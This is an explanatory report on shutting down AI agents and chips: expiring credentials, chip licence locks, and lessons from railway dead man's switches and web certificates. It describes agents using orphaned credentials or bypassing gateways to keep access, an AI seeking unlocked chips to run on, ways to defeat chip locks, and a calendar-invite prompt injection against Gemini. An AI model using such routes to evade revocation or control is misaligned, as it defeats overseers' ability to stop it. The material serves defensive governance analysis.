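Many services check a credential only when a session starts. If the bank accepts the agent's token at 08:11 and opens a session that lasts until evening, the agent can go on paying hauliers all day, even though the token expires at 08:15. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Identity Management Approach*, criticises OAuth and an older standard, SAML, for assuming that whoever has logged in stays trustworthy for the whole session. In Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026), a survey of IT and security leaders, only 34% of organisations evaluated an agent's authorisation at the moment it attempted a specific action.

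OAuth also has refresh tokens, longer-lived credentials that a program exchanges for new access tokens. If the agent's access token lasts five minutes but its refresh token lasts 90 days, someone who steals the refresh token, and any key needed to use it, may be able to keep getting new access tokens for 90 days.

Expiry doesn't recall what the agent has already sent, as the payment left in the bank's queue showed. Help Net Security's *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?*, by an author from the compliance company Sprinto, suggests that a company record when it disabled the agent's identity and when anything last acted under it. If the second time is later, the agent is still at work in some form.

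Sub-agents complicate matters because the first agent may have passed its authority on to them, in one of two main ways. In the first, the agent asks the authorisation server for a narrower token for each sub-agent. The server can refuse, and can stop renewing all of the tokens, but every request takes time. In the second, the agent makes a narrower copy of its own token without contacting anyone. South warns that there is no clear way to pass a revocation of the original down a chain of such copies. Expiry helps because a copy can't outlast the original if the token format lets holders add restrictions but never remove them. This protection is lost if the sub-agent can renew its token itself.

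Cutting off a whole family of agents may also be too much. If a freight agent and an invoicing agent share a sub-agent that looks up addresses, retiring the freight agent shouldn't disable the invoicing agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a system called VERA that removes one link in the chain of delegation and lets the shared agent keep its access as long as another independent authorisation remains. This is sensible for invoicing, but it also means that an agent with two sponsors keeps its access when only one of them refuses to authorise it.

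Other keys the agent finds are probably a bigger problem. NIST warns that an agent trying to complete its task may find orphaned credentials and use them to gain more access. People often leave keys in configuration files and logs, where an agent that can read files may find them. Cequence Security reports that companies had paused or abandoned 31% of their agent pilots, and that many of those pilots left working credentials behind.

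A company that is modernising may still have older services that accept only a fixed key. For these, South suggests a gateway that checks the agent's expiring token and then uses the fixed key on its behalf. The expiry date works as long as every request goes through the gateway. If the agent finds the fixed key and can reach the service directly, it can keep using the service after its token expires.

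A credential can also allow too much while it is still valid. The Identity Defined Security Alliance's *New Research Shows AI Agents Are Outpacing Identity Security* describes a breach that the web-hosting company Vercel disclosed in 2026. An employee had adopted an outside AI tool, and an OAuth grant gave the tool more access than it should have had. After malware compromised the tool's maker, the OAuth token gave an intruder access to Vercel's internal systems and customer environments. An earlier expiry might have given the intruder less time, but narrower permissions would have limited what they could reach.

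A fast agent can do a lot of damage before even a short-lived credential expires. If the freight agent made one $49,000 payment a second, it could send 300 payments, worth $14.7 million, before a five-minute token expired. South considers expiry by time a poor fit for such agents and suggests that credentials should also expire after a fixed number of operations. A limit of ten payments would cap the loss at $490,000. The count has to carry over when the credential is renewed, or each renewal would allow another ten payments.

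A new credential doesn't clear an agent's memory. The blog Unmitigated Risk describes an attack in which researchers at Tel Aviv University hid instructions in a calendar invitation. Google's Gemini assistant read the invitation, and when the user later typed "thanks" in an unrelated conversation, it carried out the instructions and switched on devices in the user's home. The blog recommends a fresh identity for each task, but this helps only if the agent also starts each task with a clean memory. Otherwise, the new credential goes to an agent that still holds the old instructions.

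### How many organisations do this?

Few organisations seem to have taken even the first step. In Gravitee's *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (2026), 17% of respondents gave each agent its own identity and 6% could revoke a rogue agent's access within an hour. Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents, commissioned Opinion Matters to survey 900 senior technology leaders in October 2026, 600 in the United States and 300 in Britain.

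Other surveys have broadly similar findings about identity. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026) found that agents often borrow human or shared identities. In the copy hosted by Aembit, which sells access controls for software, more than half of organisations say that agents at least sometimes inherit permissions from the identities they use, and nearly three-quarters say that agents get more access than they need. *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey in which four in ten companies hadn't worked out how their agents log in. None of these figures measures exactly the same thing as Gravitee's 17%.

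The surveys' results differ much more on speed. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) and Akeyless' *Two-Thirds of Enterprises Suspect AI Agents Have Already Accessed Unauthorized Data* (2026) both come from companies that sell identity security.

| Survey | What respondents reported |
|---|---|
| Gravitee | 6% can revoke a rogue agent's access within an hour |
| Okta | 26% can revoke access within minutes, 55% within hours; 5% can't identify or stop rogue agents |
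| Cequence Security | 32% can detect and contain an out-of-scope action automatically within minutes; 55% need hours and manual steps |
| Akeyless | on average 14 hours to detect a compromised agent, then nearly a week to contain and repair the damage |

The share Okta reports for minutes is more than four times the share Gravitee reports for an hour. Different questions and respondents may explain some of this gap. Revoking one credential is easier than containing an incident, and a security chief may be describing what should happen rather than what did happen. Self-assessment is also unreliable. In Cequence Security's survey, 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% actually limited access in that way.

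Independent figures are hard to find. The Cloud Security Alliance is a non-profit, but vendors are involved in its surveys too. Cloud Security Alliance's *Strata Survey Finds That Enterprises Are in Time to Trust Phase* states that the identity company Strata paid for an earlier survey, which had 285 responses, and helped to write the questions. All of these companies gain if buyers think that agents are out of control, so the 6% is best read as one vendor's low estimate. Still, it would be surprising if most organisations could reliably withdraw an agent's access within minutes.

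Expiring credentials would shorten only part of the delay. If Akeyless' averages are roughly right, a company takes 14 hours to discover that an agent is compromised, and the agent's credentials keep renewing automatically during that time, however short their term. Once the company knows, it can tell the issuer to stop renewing them, and every service that checks the expiry date on each request will reject the agent within one term. Without expiry, somebody has to find and cancel each credential separately, which may account for some of the week that follows the discovery.

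## How would an AI chip that needs renewed permission work?

The model behind an agent can keep computing after the agent's credential expires. Stopping the model would require a check in the chips that run it, and the usual proposal is offline licensing. The chip counts the work it does and halts when it reaches the amount allowed by a signed licence. It doesn't need an internet connection, because the licence is a small file that somebody can bring in on a storage device. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, value this because refusing a licence would stop even chips in data centres with no link to an outside network.

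Sastry, Heim and colleagues described an early form of this design in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A small extra processor on the chip would hold a signed certificate, which a regulator would renew periodically. If the certificate expired, the chip would slow down or stop. They also warned that criminals, or even a misaligned AI system, could use a remote off switch to disable computers that other people depend on.

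*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides any such scheme into three parts: a licence that sets an allowance, a meter that tracks use, and a "throttling action" that slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out. The meter could measure, for example, arithmetic operations, energy or data moved to and from memory.

### A version for chips that already exist

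*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal version designed for quick deployment. The check is part of the firmware, the low-level software that a chip loads when it starts, so an update could in principle add it to chips that customers already own.

The regulator signs each licence, a short file that names one chip, carries a serial number and allows a set number of clock cycles (ticks of the signal that times the chip's work). Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last just under a week on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

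Suppose a chip has used licence 11 and its operator has loaded licence 12. When the chip starts, it first confirms that the manufacturer signed its firmware. It then checks that licence 12 names this chip, has a higher serial number than any licence it has used before, and grants a reasonable number of cycles (not a negative number, for instance). It also checks the licence's signature against the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware. If licence 12 passes, the chip permanently records it as used, adds the cycles to its meter and starts work. The meter falls with every cycle, and at zero the chip halts and looks for licence 13. If it finds none, it sends an error message and does no computing until somebody supplies one.

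The operator can load several licences in advance so that work doesn't stop between them, but this also allows the hoarding that worried Aguirre. Petrie proposes that the regulator issue more licences only after receiving attestation that the chip has used its old ones.

The record of serial numbers has to be in memory that the owner can't reset to an earlier state, or the same licence would work for ever. According to NVIDIA's product brief, the H100, a widely used AI chip, can block a return to older firmware, which suggests that it has such memory. NVIDIA hasn't said publicly how much of that memory is free. Petrie suggests storing the record in fuses, which a chip can change but never change back, and guesses that tens or hundreds of bits might be unused.

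With 100 spare bits and one bit per licence, a chip that has to last five years can use a new licence only about every 18 days. A stolen chip would then run for nine days on average before it stopped. Restarts use up the bits faster, because the chip loses whatever remains of its licence when it powers off. A chip that restarted once a week would use up all 100 bits in less than two years. Petrie suggests that a chip short of memory could instead send the regulator a random number each time it starts and wait for a signed reply.

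Petrie estimated, roughly, that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six. In the best case, deployment would take a year. The trade-off for this speed is weaker security. The main attacks are replacing the firmware, reusing or copying licences, falsifying the meter and disabling the halt. Petrie expects the chip's existing protections to make these difficult, but concedes that physical attacks could still succeed, though perhaps not reliably on thousands of chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues rate the firmware version as easy to introduce but weak against tampering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a feasibility review, reaches a similar conclusion about meters that reuse a chip's existing performance counters, because engineers built those counters for debugging and firmware can access them.

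### Thousands of small locks

Petrie's later design, in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, moves the check into the circuitry and repeats it thousands of times. Each "security block" is a tiny circuit that does a simple job the chip needs, such as adding numbers or sending data left or right. If a block doesn't have its own permission, it stops doing that job and the chip's calculations go wrong.

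To get permission, the block generates a nonce, a random 128-bit number that it uses only once. The chip sends the nonce to the authoriser, the party that holds the signing key, probably through the chip's owner. If the authoriser agrees, it signs a licence for that nonce. The block then checks the signature against a public key in its own circuitry and confirms that the licence matches its current nonce. If both checks pass, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.

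The allowance is zero whenever the chip powers up. Each operation the block authorises reduces the allowance by one, and when it reaches zero, the block halts the essential logic it controls.

The nonce stops old licences from being reused. Suppose an owner copies Monday's licence and presents it again on Tuesday. Its signature is still valid, but it matches Monday's nonce. The block has since generated a new nonce, so it rejects the licence. It doesn't need a record of past licences, which removes the problem with the fuses.

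An old licence would work only if a block generated a nonce that the authoriser had already signed. There are 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible nonces. Petrie assumes 36 trillion past licences and calculates that each new nonce has about a 10⁻²⁵ chance of matching one of them. But the paper's own figures (1,000 blocks on each of a million chips, two licences a day, five years) give 3.65 trillion licences, a tenth of that total. A match is very unlikely with either number. Even with the larger one, an attacker who made a block generate a billion nonces a second for a century would have about a one in three million chance of a match.

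This assumes the nonces are random. An attacker might try to bias the generator, so Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness and giving some blocks a stored counter instead.

Petrie estimates that each block would need under 40,000 transistors. The circuit that checks signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and the random-number generator adds fewer than 100 gates. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, about 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. The engineering effort is less certain, since fitting thousands of blocks into a chip could complicate its physical design.

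### What the repetition buys, and what it costs

An attacker has to succeed only once if the chip has a single lock. If it has 10,000, an attacker who can disable each lock 99.9% of the time without damaging the chip has only about a one in 22,000 chance of disabling them all. But if the success rate per lock is 99.99%, that chance rises to 37%.

These figures hold only if the chance of defeating each block is independent of the others. A flaw in the shared design could let an attacker defeat every block, so having more blocks would add little protection. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several designs, including some that use different cryptography and some that use none. Attackers could also induce electrical errors, physically edit the circuits, or corrupt the chip's design or manufacture.

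Repeating the blocks also makes an otherwise working chip more likely to fail. If one block in a million were defective, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would contain at least one. Petrie acknowledges that faulty blocks could stop legitimate use, but expects chipmakers to manage this risk as they do for other chip components.

A power cut could cause many false suspensions at once. Even licences that last for days don't prevent this, because every chip's allowance resets to zero when it loses power. If a storm cuts off both the electricity and the network, the chips stay idle after the power returns until new licences arrive.

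The allowance also measures work, so it only roughly limits time. A licence meant to cover a day at full speed would last ten days on a chip running at a tenth of that speed. A thief could stretch a stolen chip's last licence by running the chip slowly, but would get less work from it each day. The firmware design's limit on clock cycles is closer to a true time limit, because the count mostly keeps rising while the chip is on.

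The number of signatures is another difficulty. If a million chips had 10,000 blocks each, and every block needed two licences a day, the system would need 20 billion signatures a day, or about 230,000 a second. Software would have to do the signing, and people could at most decide which owners or data centres it should sign for. O'Gara and colleagues list checking licences across hundreds of thousands of chips as an open problem.

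### Stolen and lost keys

All of this depends on the authoriser's private key. Anyone who steals it can issue unlimited licences that the chips will accept as genuine. If someone destroys every copy, nobody can issue new licences, and each chip stops permanently when its allowance runs out.

Recovering from theft of the regulator's private key is easier with the firmware design, because the manufacturer could replace the matching public key with a firmware update. However, this makes the manufacturer's signing key a target as well, because anyone who had it could sign firmware that leaves out the licence check. In the embedded design, the public key is part of the circuit and nobody can change it after manufacture. This protects it from tampering, but a stolen private key could keep unlocking those chips for as long as they work. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches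 of chips to limit the damage.

Keeping more copies of a key guards against loss but gives thieves more places to steal it from. Petrie proposes backups in several locations, specialised hardware to hold the keys, and a quorum of signers like the one Aguirre suggested for his governors.

Suppose there are five key-holders. Each year, every holder has a 1% chance of having its key stolen and a separate 1% chance of destroying it by accident. For simplicity, assume that a holder whose key is stolen still has a working copy.

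| Arrangement | Chance that a thief can issue licences | Chance that nobody can |
|---|---|---|
| One key, one copy | 1% | 1% |
| One key, five copies | 4.9% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Five different keys, all must sign | 1 in 10 billion | 4.9% |
| Five different keys, any three must sign | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The quorum of three does well on both counts, but the percentages are invented and the calculation assumes independent failures. If all five holders bought the same storage device and it had a security flaw, one thief might get all five keys. Because so many signatures are needed, the keys would also be in constant use on fast machines, which makes them harder to protect than a key that somebody takes out of a safe once a year. Choosing the five holders is as much a political question as a technical one.

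### Who the lock is for

The main adversary in Petrie's threat model is a secret, non-governmental project with perhaps a billion dollars and a plan to unlock more than 10,000 chips. A harder case is a state that has the chips and doesn't mind being seen to attack them.

If an AI system misbehaves on properly licensed chips, every block works as intended and the AI keeps running until somebody refuses the next licence. The paper does not specify how the authoriser would decide whether to refuse it. Like an agent's short-lived credentials, the lock protects against theft but does not stop an AI whose operator and authoriser both think all is well.

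A licence also applies to a chip regardless of which model runs on it. If many customers share a cloud company's chips, an authoriser who wants to stop one customer's model must either stop everyone else's work on those chips too or rely on the cloud company to remove the model. Petrie suggests that later versions could use licences for particular model weights. That would be a large addition to a block that currently only checks one signature and counts down.

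### Has anyone built one?

Neither of Petrie's papers reports a prototype. In 2025 O'Gara and colleagues called research on hardware licensing for AI "nascent". The closest commercial example they give is Intel On Demand, which sells customers licences to unlock certain features of a chip. It shows that a chipmaker can sell hardware with functions locked behind a licence, but it is much weaker evidence that a lock would withstand a billion-dollar effort to break it, since few of Intel's customers can have had a reason to try.

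Location checks are further along. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports chip-tracking legislation, says working prototypes exist on H100 chips. A location check typically measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server in a known place. The result can show a regulator that a chip may have moved, but the check doesn't stop the chip from computing.

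*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to fully develop on-chip metering, and that widespread deployment would take another four years. Even if work had begun in 2026, the mechanism would not be common until between 2031 and 2034.

Chips without the locks would still exist then. Nobody can add the embedded blocks to a finished chip. A firmware update could add locks to some existing chips, but only if they have the right security features and their owners install it. Petrie suggests requiring owners by law to install the update, or making it a condition of buying more chips.

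The old, unlocked chips would supply a shrinking share of total computing power. Petrie's 2025 paper cites Luke Emberson and David Owen's finding that the stock of computing power from NVIDIA chips doubles every ten months. If that continued for four years after the last unlocked chip left the factory, unlocked chips would supply less than 4% of NVIDIA computing power. But their number would fall only through wear and scrapping, and a secret project, or an AI looking for somewhere to run, would need only enough of them for its own purposes.

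### What Congress is about to require

US lawmakers considered something close to a licence check. Reuters reported in 2025 that Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who had worked as a physicist and designed chips, planned a bill with two parts. Regulators would write rules for tracking chips after sale, and for stopping chips from starting up if they lacked a proper licence under export controls. (That licence is a legal approval to sell the chip abroad, not the signed file in Petrie's designs.)

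The tracking has survived without the start-up lock. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a draft of the resulting Chip Security Act that avoided mandatory kill switches and postponed performance throttling until after a feasibility study. By May 2026, the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) listed the likely mechanisms as on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers. The office expected the extra work to require the equivalent of ten full-time government employees.

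In June, Representative Bill Huizenga offered an amendment to the annual defence bill (Huizenga, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). Under one clause, nothing in the amendment directs the Commerce Secretary to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch". Offline licensing would fit that description because it halts a chip when its licence isn't renewed. The clause doesn't ban such mechanisms, and the amendment orders later studies of ways to prevent unauthorised use. The amendment also doesn't apply to chips inside the United States, so it wouldn't cover the largest AI companies' American data centres.

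Under this text, a chip that stopped responding would keep working. If a check failed to confirm that a chip hadn't gone to a forbidden destination, the Secretary could require a report to the Commerce Department, after allowing reasonable time for verification or repair. Officials could then investigate. The mechanism is therefore an alarm, much like the agent heartbeat that changes a label on a server without stopping the agent.

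By November 2026 the Senate's defence bill included the act, although the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders cleared the act for the final version of the bill in early December. Congress still had to pass the bill, but it has passed a defence bill in each of the past fifty years.

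The chip industry opposed the act for most of that time. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In September, Nvidia and AMD were seeking changes to the act, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*.

Foster disputes the claim that tracking may be infeasible. He told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said privately, but never in writing, that the company could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports the interview and says Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. This is one lawmaker's account, and he is sponsoring the bill.

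Nvidia's own actions have since made the claim harder to defend. In the week that congressional leaders cleared the act, Nvidia said it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of chips for US government audits. It also signalled that it was open to government limits on exports to US adversaries, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Chipmakers would probably resist licensing more than tracking, because foreign customers have more to fear from a chip whose permission a US regulator can let expire than from one that reports its location.

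## How reliable have dead man's switches been in trains and machines?

Nobody has reported a prototype of Petrie's chip locks, so there is no record of how they fail. Railways, however, have used dead man's switches for about a century. Railway accidents show how such a safeguard can fail even when every part works, though they don't provide a failure rate.

Histories often cite the Malbone Street wreck in Brooklyn as one reason dead man's switches spread in New York. On 1 November 1918, a train carrying about 650 people entered a sharply curved tunnel much too fast and derailed, killing at least 93 of them. But the motorman, a dispatcher standing in during a strike, was conscious and survived. A dead man's switch does not stop a conscious driver from speeding, which requires equipment that enforces the speed limit.

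### Waterfall: a leg heavy enough to hold the pedal

On 31 January 2003, a passenger train overturned near Waterfall, south of Sydney, after entering a 60 km/h curve at about 117 km/h. The driver and six of the 47 passengers died. The NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation* found a high probability that a medical condition had incapacitated the driver shortly after he left Waterfall station, while the controller was at full power.

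The train's dead man's switch applied the emergency brakes unless the driver kept either a handle twisted or a foot pedal in a central position. Pressing the pedal too hard also triggered the brakes, so a driver who slumped onto it with his full weight should have stopped the train. The device passed its tests after the crash.

The problem was that the weight of a resting leg could hold the pedal in place. On this train and five others, investigators found that it took 84 to 96 newtons to set the pedal but only 39 to 54 to keep it there, roughly the weight of a 4 to 5.5 kg bag. The specification set no minimum for the holding force.

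The investigators had three police officers of the driver's height and build feign unconsciousness in a simulator. A person over 110 kg with both feet forward on the pedal held it in position without trying. A person of the driver's build also did so with one foot on the pedal and his legs crossed, or with a knee or foot wedged under the console or heater. Tests on a moving train confirmed the results. An unconscious driver could sometimes keep the handle twisted too, but the testers couldn't reproduce this reliably.

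The railway had known about the weakness for over 14 years. In November 1988, an instructor told the manager responsible for the new trains that "the weight of my legs will hold the deadman during motoring". The manufacturer replied in 1990 that it couldn't reproduce the effect, then conceded in 1991 that it was theoretically possible for a driver over 115 kg. The driver at Waterfall weighed about 118 kg. The railway commissioned risk assessments and studies of an additional safety device, but the NSW Ministry of Transport found no evidence that anyone had improved the switch's safety function. The manufacturer's lawyers argued that no pedal could be free of limitations and that the railway's specification hadn't required such a pedal.

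Routine tests couldn't have revealed the fault. Drivers checked the pedal's basic operation every day, and every 90 days an engineer pressed it until a light came on, but neither test checked whether the pedal would release under the leg of an unconscious driver. The pedal could have passed its daily test for another 14 years. An AI agent could similarly have a fault that its automated test can't detect.

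Other safeguards had come to depend on the pedal, including the railway's medical procedures, which were based on the assumption that it could not fail. The guard at the back of the train could also have applied the emergency brake, but he hadn't been trained to recognise a speeding train, and some junior guards were reluctant to challenge drivers. The guard's lawyer told the inquiry that he may have been in a microsleep for up to 30 seconds.

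Sydney's trains have since gained a device that checks whether the driver is responding, and rail workers' medical examinations now include heart assessments. ONRSR, Australia's national rail safety regulator, says it and its predecessor in New South Wales reported quarterly on progress with the inquiry's recommendations from 2005 to 2020.

### Hinton: a pedal that crews weighed down

On 8 February 1986, a Canadian National (CN) freight train ran past a stop signal near Hinton, Alberta, and onto a single track, where it hit a passenger train head-on. The collision killed 23 people and injured 71. Neither train had braked. Justice René Foisy led the public inquiry, which heard 150 witnesses.

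The freight locomotive had a simpler pedal than the one at Waterfall. If the driver's foot came off it, a whistle sounded, and six seconds later the brakes came on and the engine dropped to idle. But many drivers regularly held the pedal down with something other than a foot, sometimes for a whole trip. The inquiry accepted that holding a foot in place for hours was uncomfortable, but called the workaround irresponsible and noted that drivers stopped using it when a supervisor was in the cab.

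Foisy (1986) concluded in the *Report of the Commission of Inquiry into the Hinton Train Collision* that the unions, management and the regulator had long known about the practice. A senior CN executive testified that the company had adjusted the pedal's tension, tried strict supervision and helped develop an early alerter in the 1960s.

No one knows whether anyone had weighed down the pedal that morning. The driver had slept for at most three and a half hours, and his health was so poor that the inquiry couldn't rule out a heart attack or stroke. He may have bypassed the pedal, or his foot may have stayed on it. Hinton is therefore good evidence that crews disabled the device, but much weaker evidence that disabling it caused the crash.

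CN had a better device, called the "reset safety control". The second locomotive on the freight train had one, but it worked only in the leading cab. CN had agreed with the drivers' union to put locomotives with more comfortable cabs in front, whichever safety device they had. From 1978 to 1985, CN fitted the new device to 459 of its roughly 1,800 locomotives. At that pace, fitting the rest would have taken about another 20 years.

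The crash also bears on the American rule that lets a train with a broken alerter continue if a second person can apply the brake. The freight train had two such people, one in the cab with the driver and one at the back, who was required to stop the train if he couldn't reach the front by radio. Both were short of sleep, like the driver. A second person adds less protection than it seems to if whatever disables the driver also affects that person.

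Foisy wanted Canada to go further, with systems that stop a train whenever it disobeys a signal, whatever the crew is doing. Canada was still debating this almost four decades later. In November 2023, a CN freight train in Montreal passed a signal limiting it to 15 miles an hour and hit a stationary commuter train, injuring six people. The commuter train came into view too late for the freight crew to stop, according to Progressive Railroading's *Safety board calls on Transport Canada to adopt automatic train control technology* (2025). Global News' *Transportation Safety Board calls for interim fail-safe measures after Montreal crash* reports that the board wants backup mechanisms on trains immediately.

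### Asking for a fresh response

CN's reset safety control is a vigilance device, a type of timer that American rules call an alerter. The driver has to press a button or move one of the controls every so often, so the steady pressure of a brick or an unconscious leg isn't enough.

CN's version waited between 20 and 127 seconds before the first warning, depending on the train's speed, and the warnings took about 23 seconds more, so the brakes came on between 43 and 150 seconds after the driver's last action. The freight train at Hinton passed the warning signal at about 59 miles an hour (95 km/h). At that speed it would cover 1.1 km in 43 seconds and 4 km in 150. It entered the single track at a set of points just over 4 km past the signal. If the driver had last touched a control at the signal, the shortest cycle would have left about 3 km for braking, and the longest almost none.

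A vigilance device would also have had little time to act at Waterfall. The driver probably did nothing after applying full power, and the train passed a signal further along about 68 seconds later. Only devices that adjusted to the train's speed and the driver's use of the controls could complete their cycle in under a minute. A study for the inquiry found that one of these, already in use on the railway's double-deck intercity trains, would have slowed the train enough to keep it upright. But the NSW Ministry of Transport warned that on another stretch of track a train might reach a dangerous speed before even the fastest device had finished its cycle, so it didn't consider vigilance devices a completely reliable substitute for a pedal.

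Vigilance devices can also fail in a way that a pedal can't. A driver who has pressed the button thousands of times may do so while half asleep or thinking about something else, so a recent press is weak evidence that he has seen the signal ahead. The device accepts the same press every time, whereas the chip licences in Petrie's later design have to answer a new random number each time.

The earlier formula for exposure gives an idea of how much this could matter. Suppose the full cycle takes 60 seconds and an inattentive driver resets the device by habit nine times out of ten (an invented figure). With q = 0.9, the mean time before the brakes come on is 570 seconds, compared with 30 seconds if the driver never reset the device by habit. A train at 95 km/h would travel about 15 km in 570 seconds.

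Neither accident helps estimate the real figure, because neither leading cab had a vigilance device. Accident records are a poor source anyway, because a log records button presses but not the driver's alertness. To measure habitual resetting, researchers would need to compare button presses with drivers' eye movements or brain activity, in a simulator or on real trains.

Drivers can also sometimes bypass the devices deliberately. Foisy considered CN's version much harder to tamper with than the pedal, although the inquiry heard some evidence that drivers could bypass it. He still thought the train would have been far more likely to stop with the device in its leading cab. This seems right, because the device would have applied the brakes if the driver was unconscious, and the alarm might have woken him if he was asleep.

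### Watchdog timers

Watchdog timers, which reboot a computer when its software hangs, have the same problem with habitual resetting, though in their case the cause is how programmers write the software. Ideally, the program resets the timer at the end of its main loop, so that the reset happens only if the earlier steps have finished.

Programmers sometimes put the reset in a timer interrupt instead, a short routine that the processor pauses its other work to run at fixed intervals. If the main program gets stuck, the interrupt usually still runs and keeps resetting the watchdog before it times out, so the computer could stay stuck for days without a restart.

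In 2013, an Oklahoma jury heard *Bookout v. Toyota*, a case about a fatal crash in a 2005 Camry. Michael Barr, a software expert for the plaintiffs, testified that a timer interrupt reset the watchdog in the car's throttle computer, so the watchdog couldn't detect the failure of most of the computer's tasks, including the one that set the throttle. The jury found against Toyota.

The case is better evidence that the watchdog timer was weak than that software caused the crash. Toyota denied that its software was to blame, and an earlier NASA study for the US road-safety regulator had not found an electronic cause for unintended acceleration in Toyota's cars.

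A common remedy is to make each task set a flag when it finishes its work. The reset routine resets the watchdog only if all the flags are set, then clears the flags for the next round. If a task stops, its flag stays unset and the watchdog triggers a restart. However, a task that keeps running but produces wrong answers will still set its flag.

Automatic renewal of the freight agent's credential works like the timer interrupt if nothing checks the agent's work.

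### What the record can measure

To judge how reliable a dead man's switch is, we would need to know how often it fails to stop the machine when it should, how often it stops the machine needlessly, and how often users bypass it. The railway inquiries offer some evidence about the first and third, but no usable rate for any of the three.

The dead man's switch clearly failed to stop the train at Waterfall, and may have failed at Hinton too. To calculate a failure rate, we would also need to know how often a driver collapsed and the device worked. Those cases are easy to miss because a safe stop delays the train but doesn't lead to a public inquiry. Accident records therefore make the devices look less reliable than they are.

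Routine tests have the opposite bias. The railway had no preventive maintenance programme for the pedal because it considered the number of failures insignificant, but it was counting only faulty parts as failures. Even with realistic tests, engineers would need about 300 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a device fails less than 1% of the time. A test with three volunteers can reveal a fault, which would have been enough in 1988, but it can't measure how common the fault is.

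According to a later estimate, 44% of Sydney's train drivers had legs heavy enough to hold the pedal down. The device would not necessarily have failed in 44% of collapses, because the outcome also depended on how the driver was sitting and where his feet landed. But the estimate suggests that the driver at Waterfall was not an extreme case, and that the manufacturer's limit of 115 kg may have been too high.

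Neither crash provides evidence about how often the switches stop trains needlessly, because in both the brakes stayed off. A railway could measure this rate by using data loggers to count the automatic brake applications that happened while the driver was well and in control. The train at Waterfall had two loggers, but nobody had yet put them into service.

The best evidence that drivers bypass dead man's switches comes from Sydney's trains. Some drivers told investigators that colleagues wedged the stick of a red signal flag between the desk and the dead man's pedal. Investigators then examined 29 randomly chosen cars and found matching wear marks in the footwell of every one. Eight also had a gum-like substance there, apparently to hold a stick in place. If the sample was fair, at least 90% of the fleet probably had such marks.

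The marks don't show what share of drivers bypassed the pedal, or on what share of journeys they did it. A few drivers could have marked many cars over 15 years, and maintenance staff may have made some of the marks while working on the trains. Drivers also reportedly used elastic bands and bags to hold the handle in place.

Discomfort explains at least some of this behaviour. Sydney's drivers had complained that using the switch caused injuries similar to repetitive strain injury, and CN's drivers disliked keeping a foot on the pedal for hours. The three rates are therefore connected. If engineers had made Sydney's pedal harder to hold down, an unconscious driver's leg would have been less likely to keep it in place, but healthy drivers would have had more needless stops and more reason to hold the pedal down with the flag.

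## What does the record of internet certificates show?

There are better records for websites than for railways. A site has to show its certificate to anyone who connects, so researchers can collect millions of certificates by contacting one internet address after another. The web also lets researchers compare revocation with expiry, which railways don't. Web engineers relied for years on revoking bad certificates, but this worked so poorly that they are now moving to certificates that expire sooner.

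The main danger is theft of a private key. Anyone who steals a bank's key can pose as the bank for as long as browsers accept its certificate.

### Why revocation failed so often

A revocation works only if the site's owner requests it, the issuer publishes it and the browser checks for it. Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that became public in April 2014, tested all three steps. It let attackers steal private keys without leaving a trace, so owners of affected sites needed to get new keys and revoke their old certificates.

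*An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome and colleagues, 2015) used 74 scans of the internet from October 2013 to March 2015. The scans found 38.5 million different certificates, of which 5.07 million had been valid at some point. The rest included certificates that Wi-Fi routers sign for themselves. By the end of the study, issuers had revoked more than 8% of the certificates that hadn't yet expired, mostly because of the Heartbleed security flaw. Before Heartbleed, they had revoked a little over 1%.

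The 8% should have been much higher. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier measurement in which only about 13% of the site owners who should have revoked their certificates had done so a month after the announcement.

Browsers did little better. The researchers tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system against 244 arrangements of certificates. With default settings, none of the browsers checked every certificate and rejected those it couldn't check. None of the mobile browsers checked at all.

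To check whether a certificate had been revoked, a browser could download the issuer's list of revoked certificates, which was 51 KB for the median certificate and 76 MB in the worst case. It could instead ask the issuer about a single certificate, but this delayed the page and revealed to the issuer which site the person was visiting.

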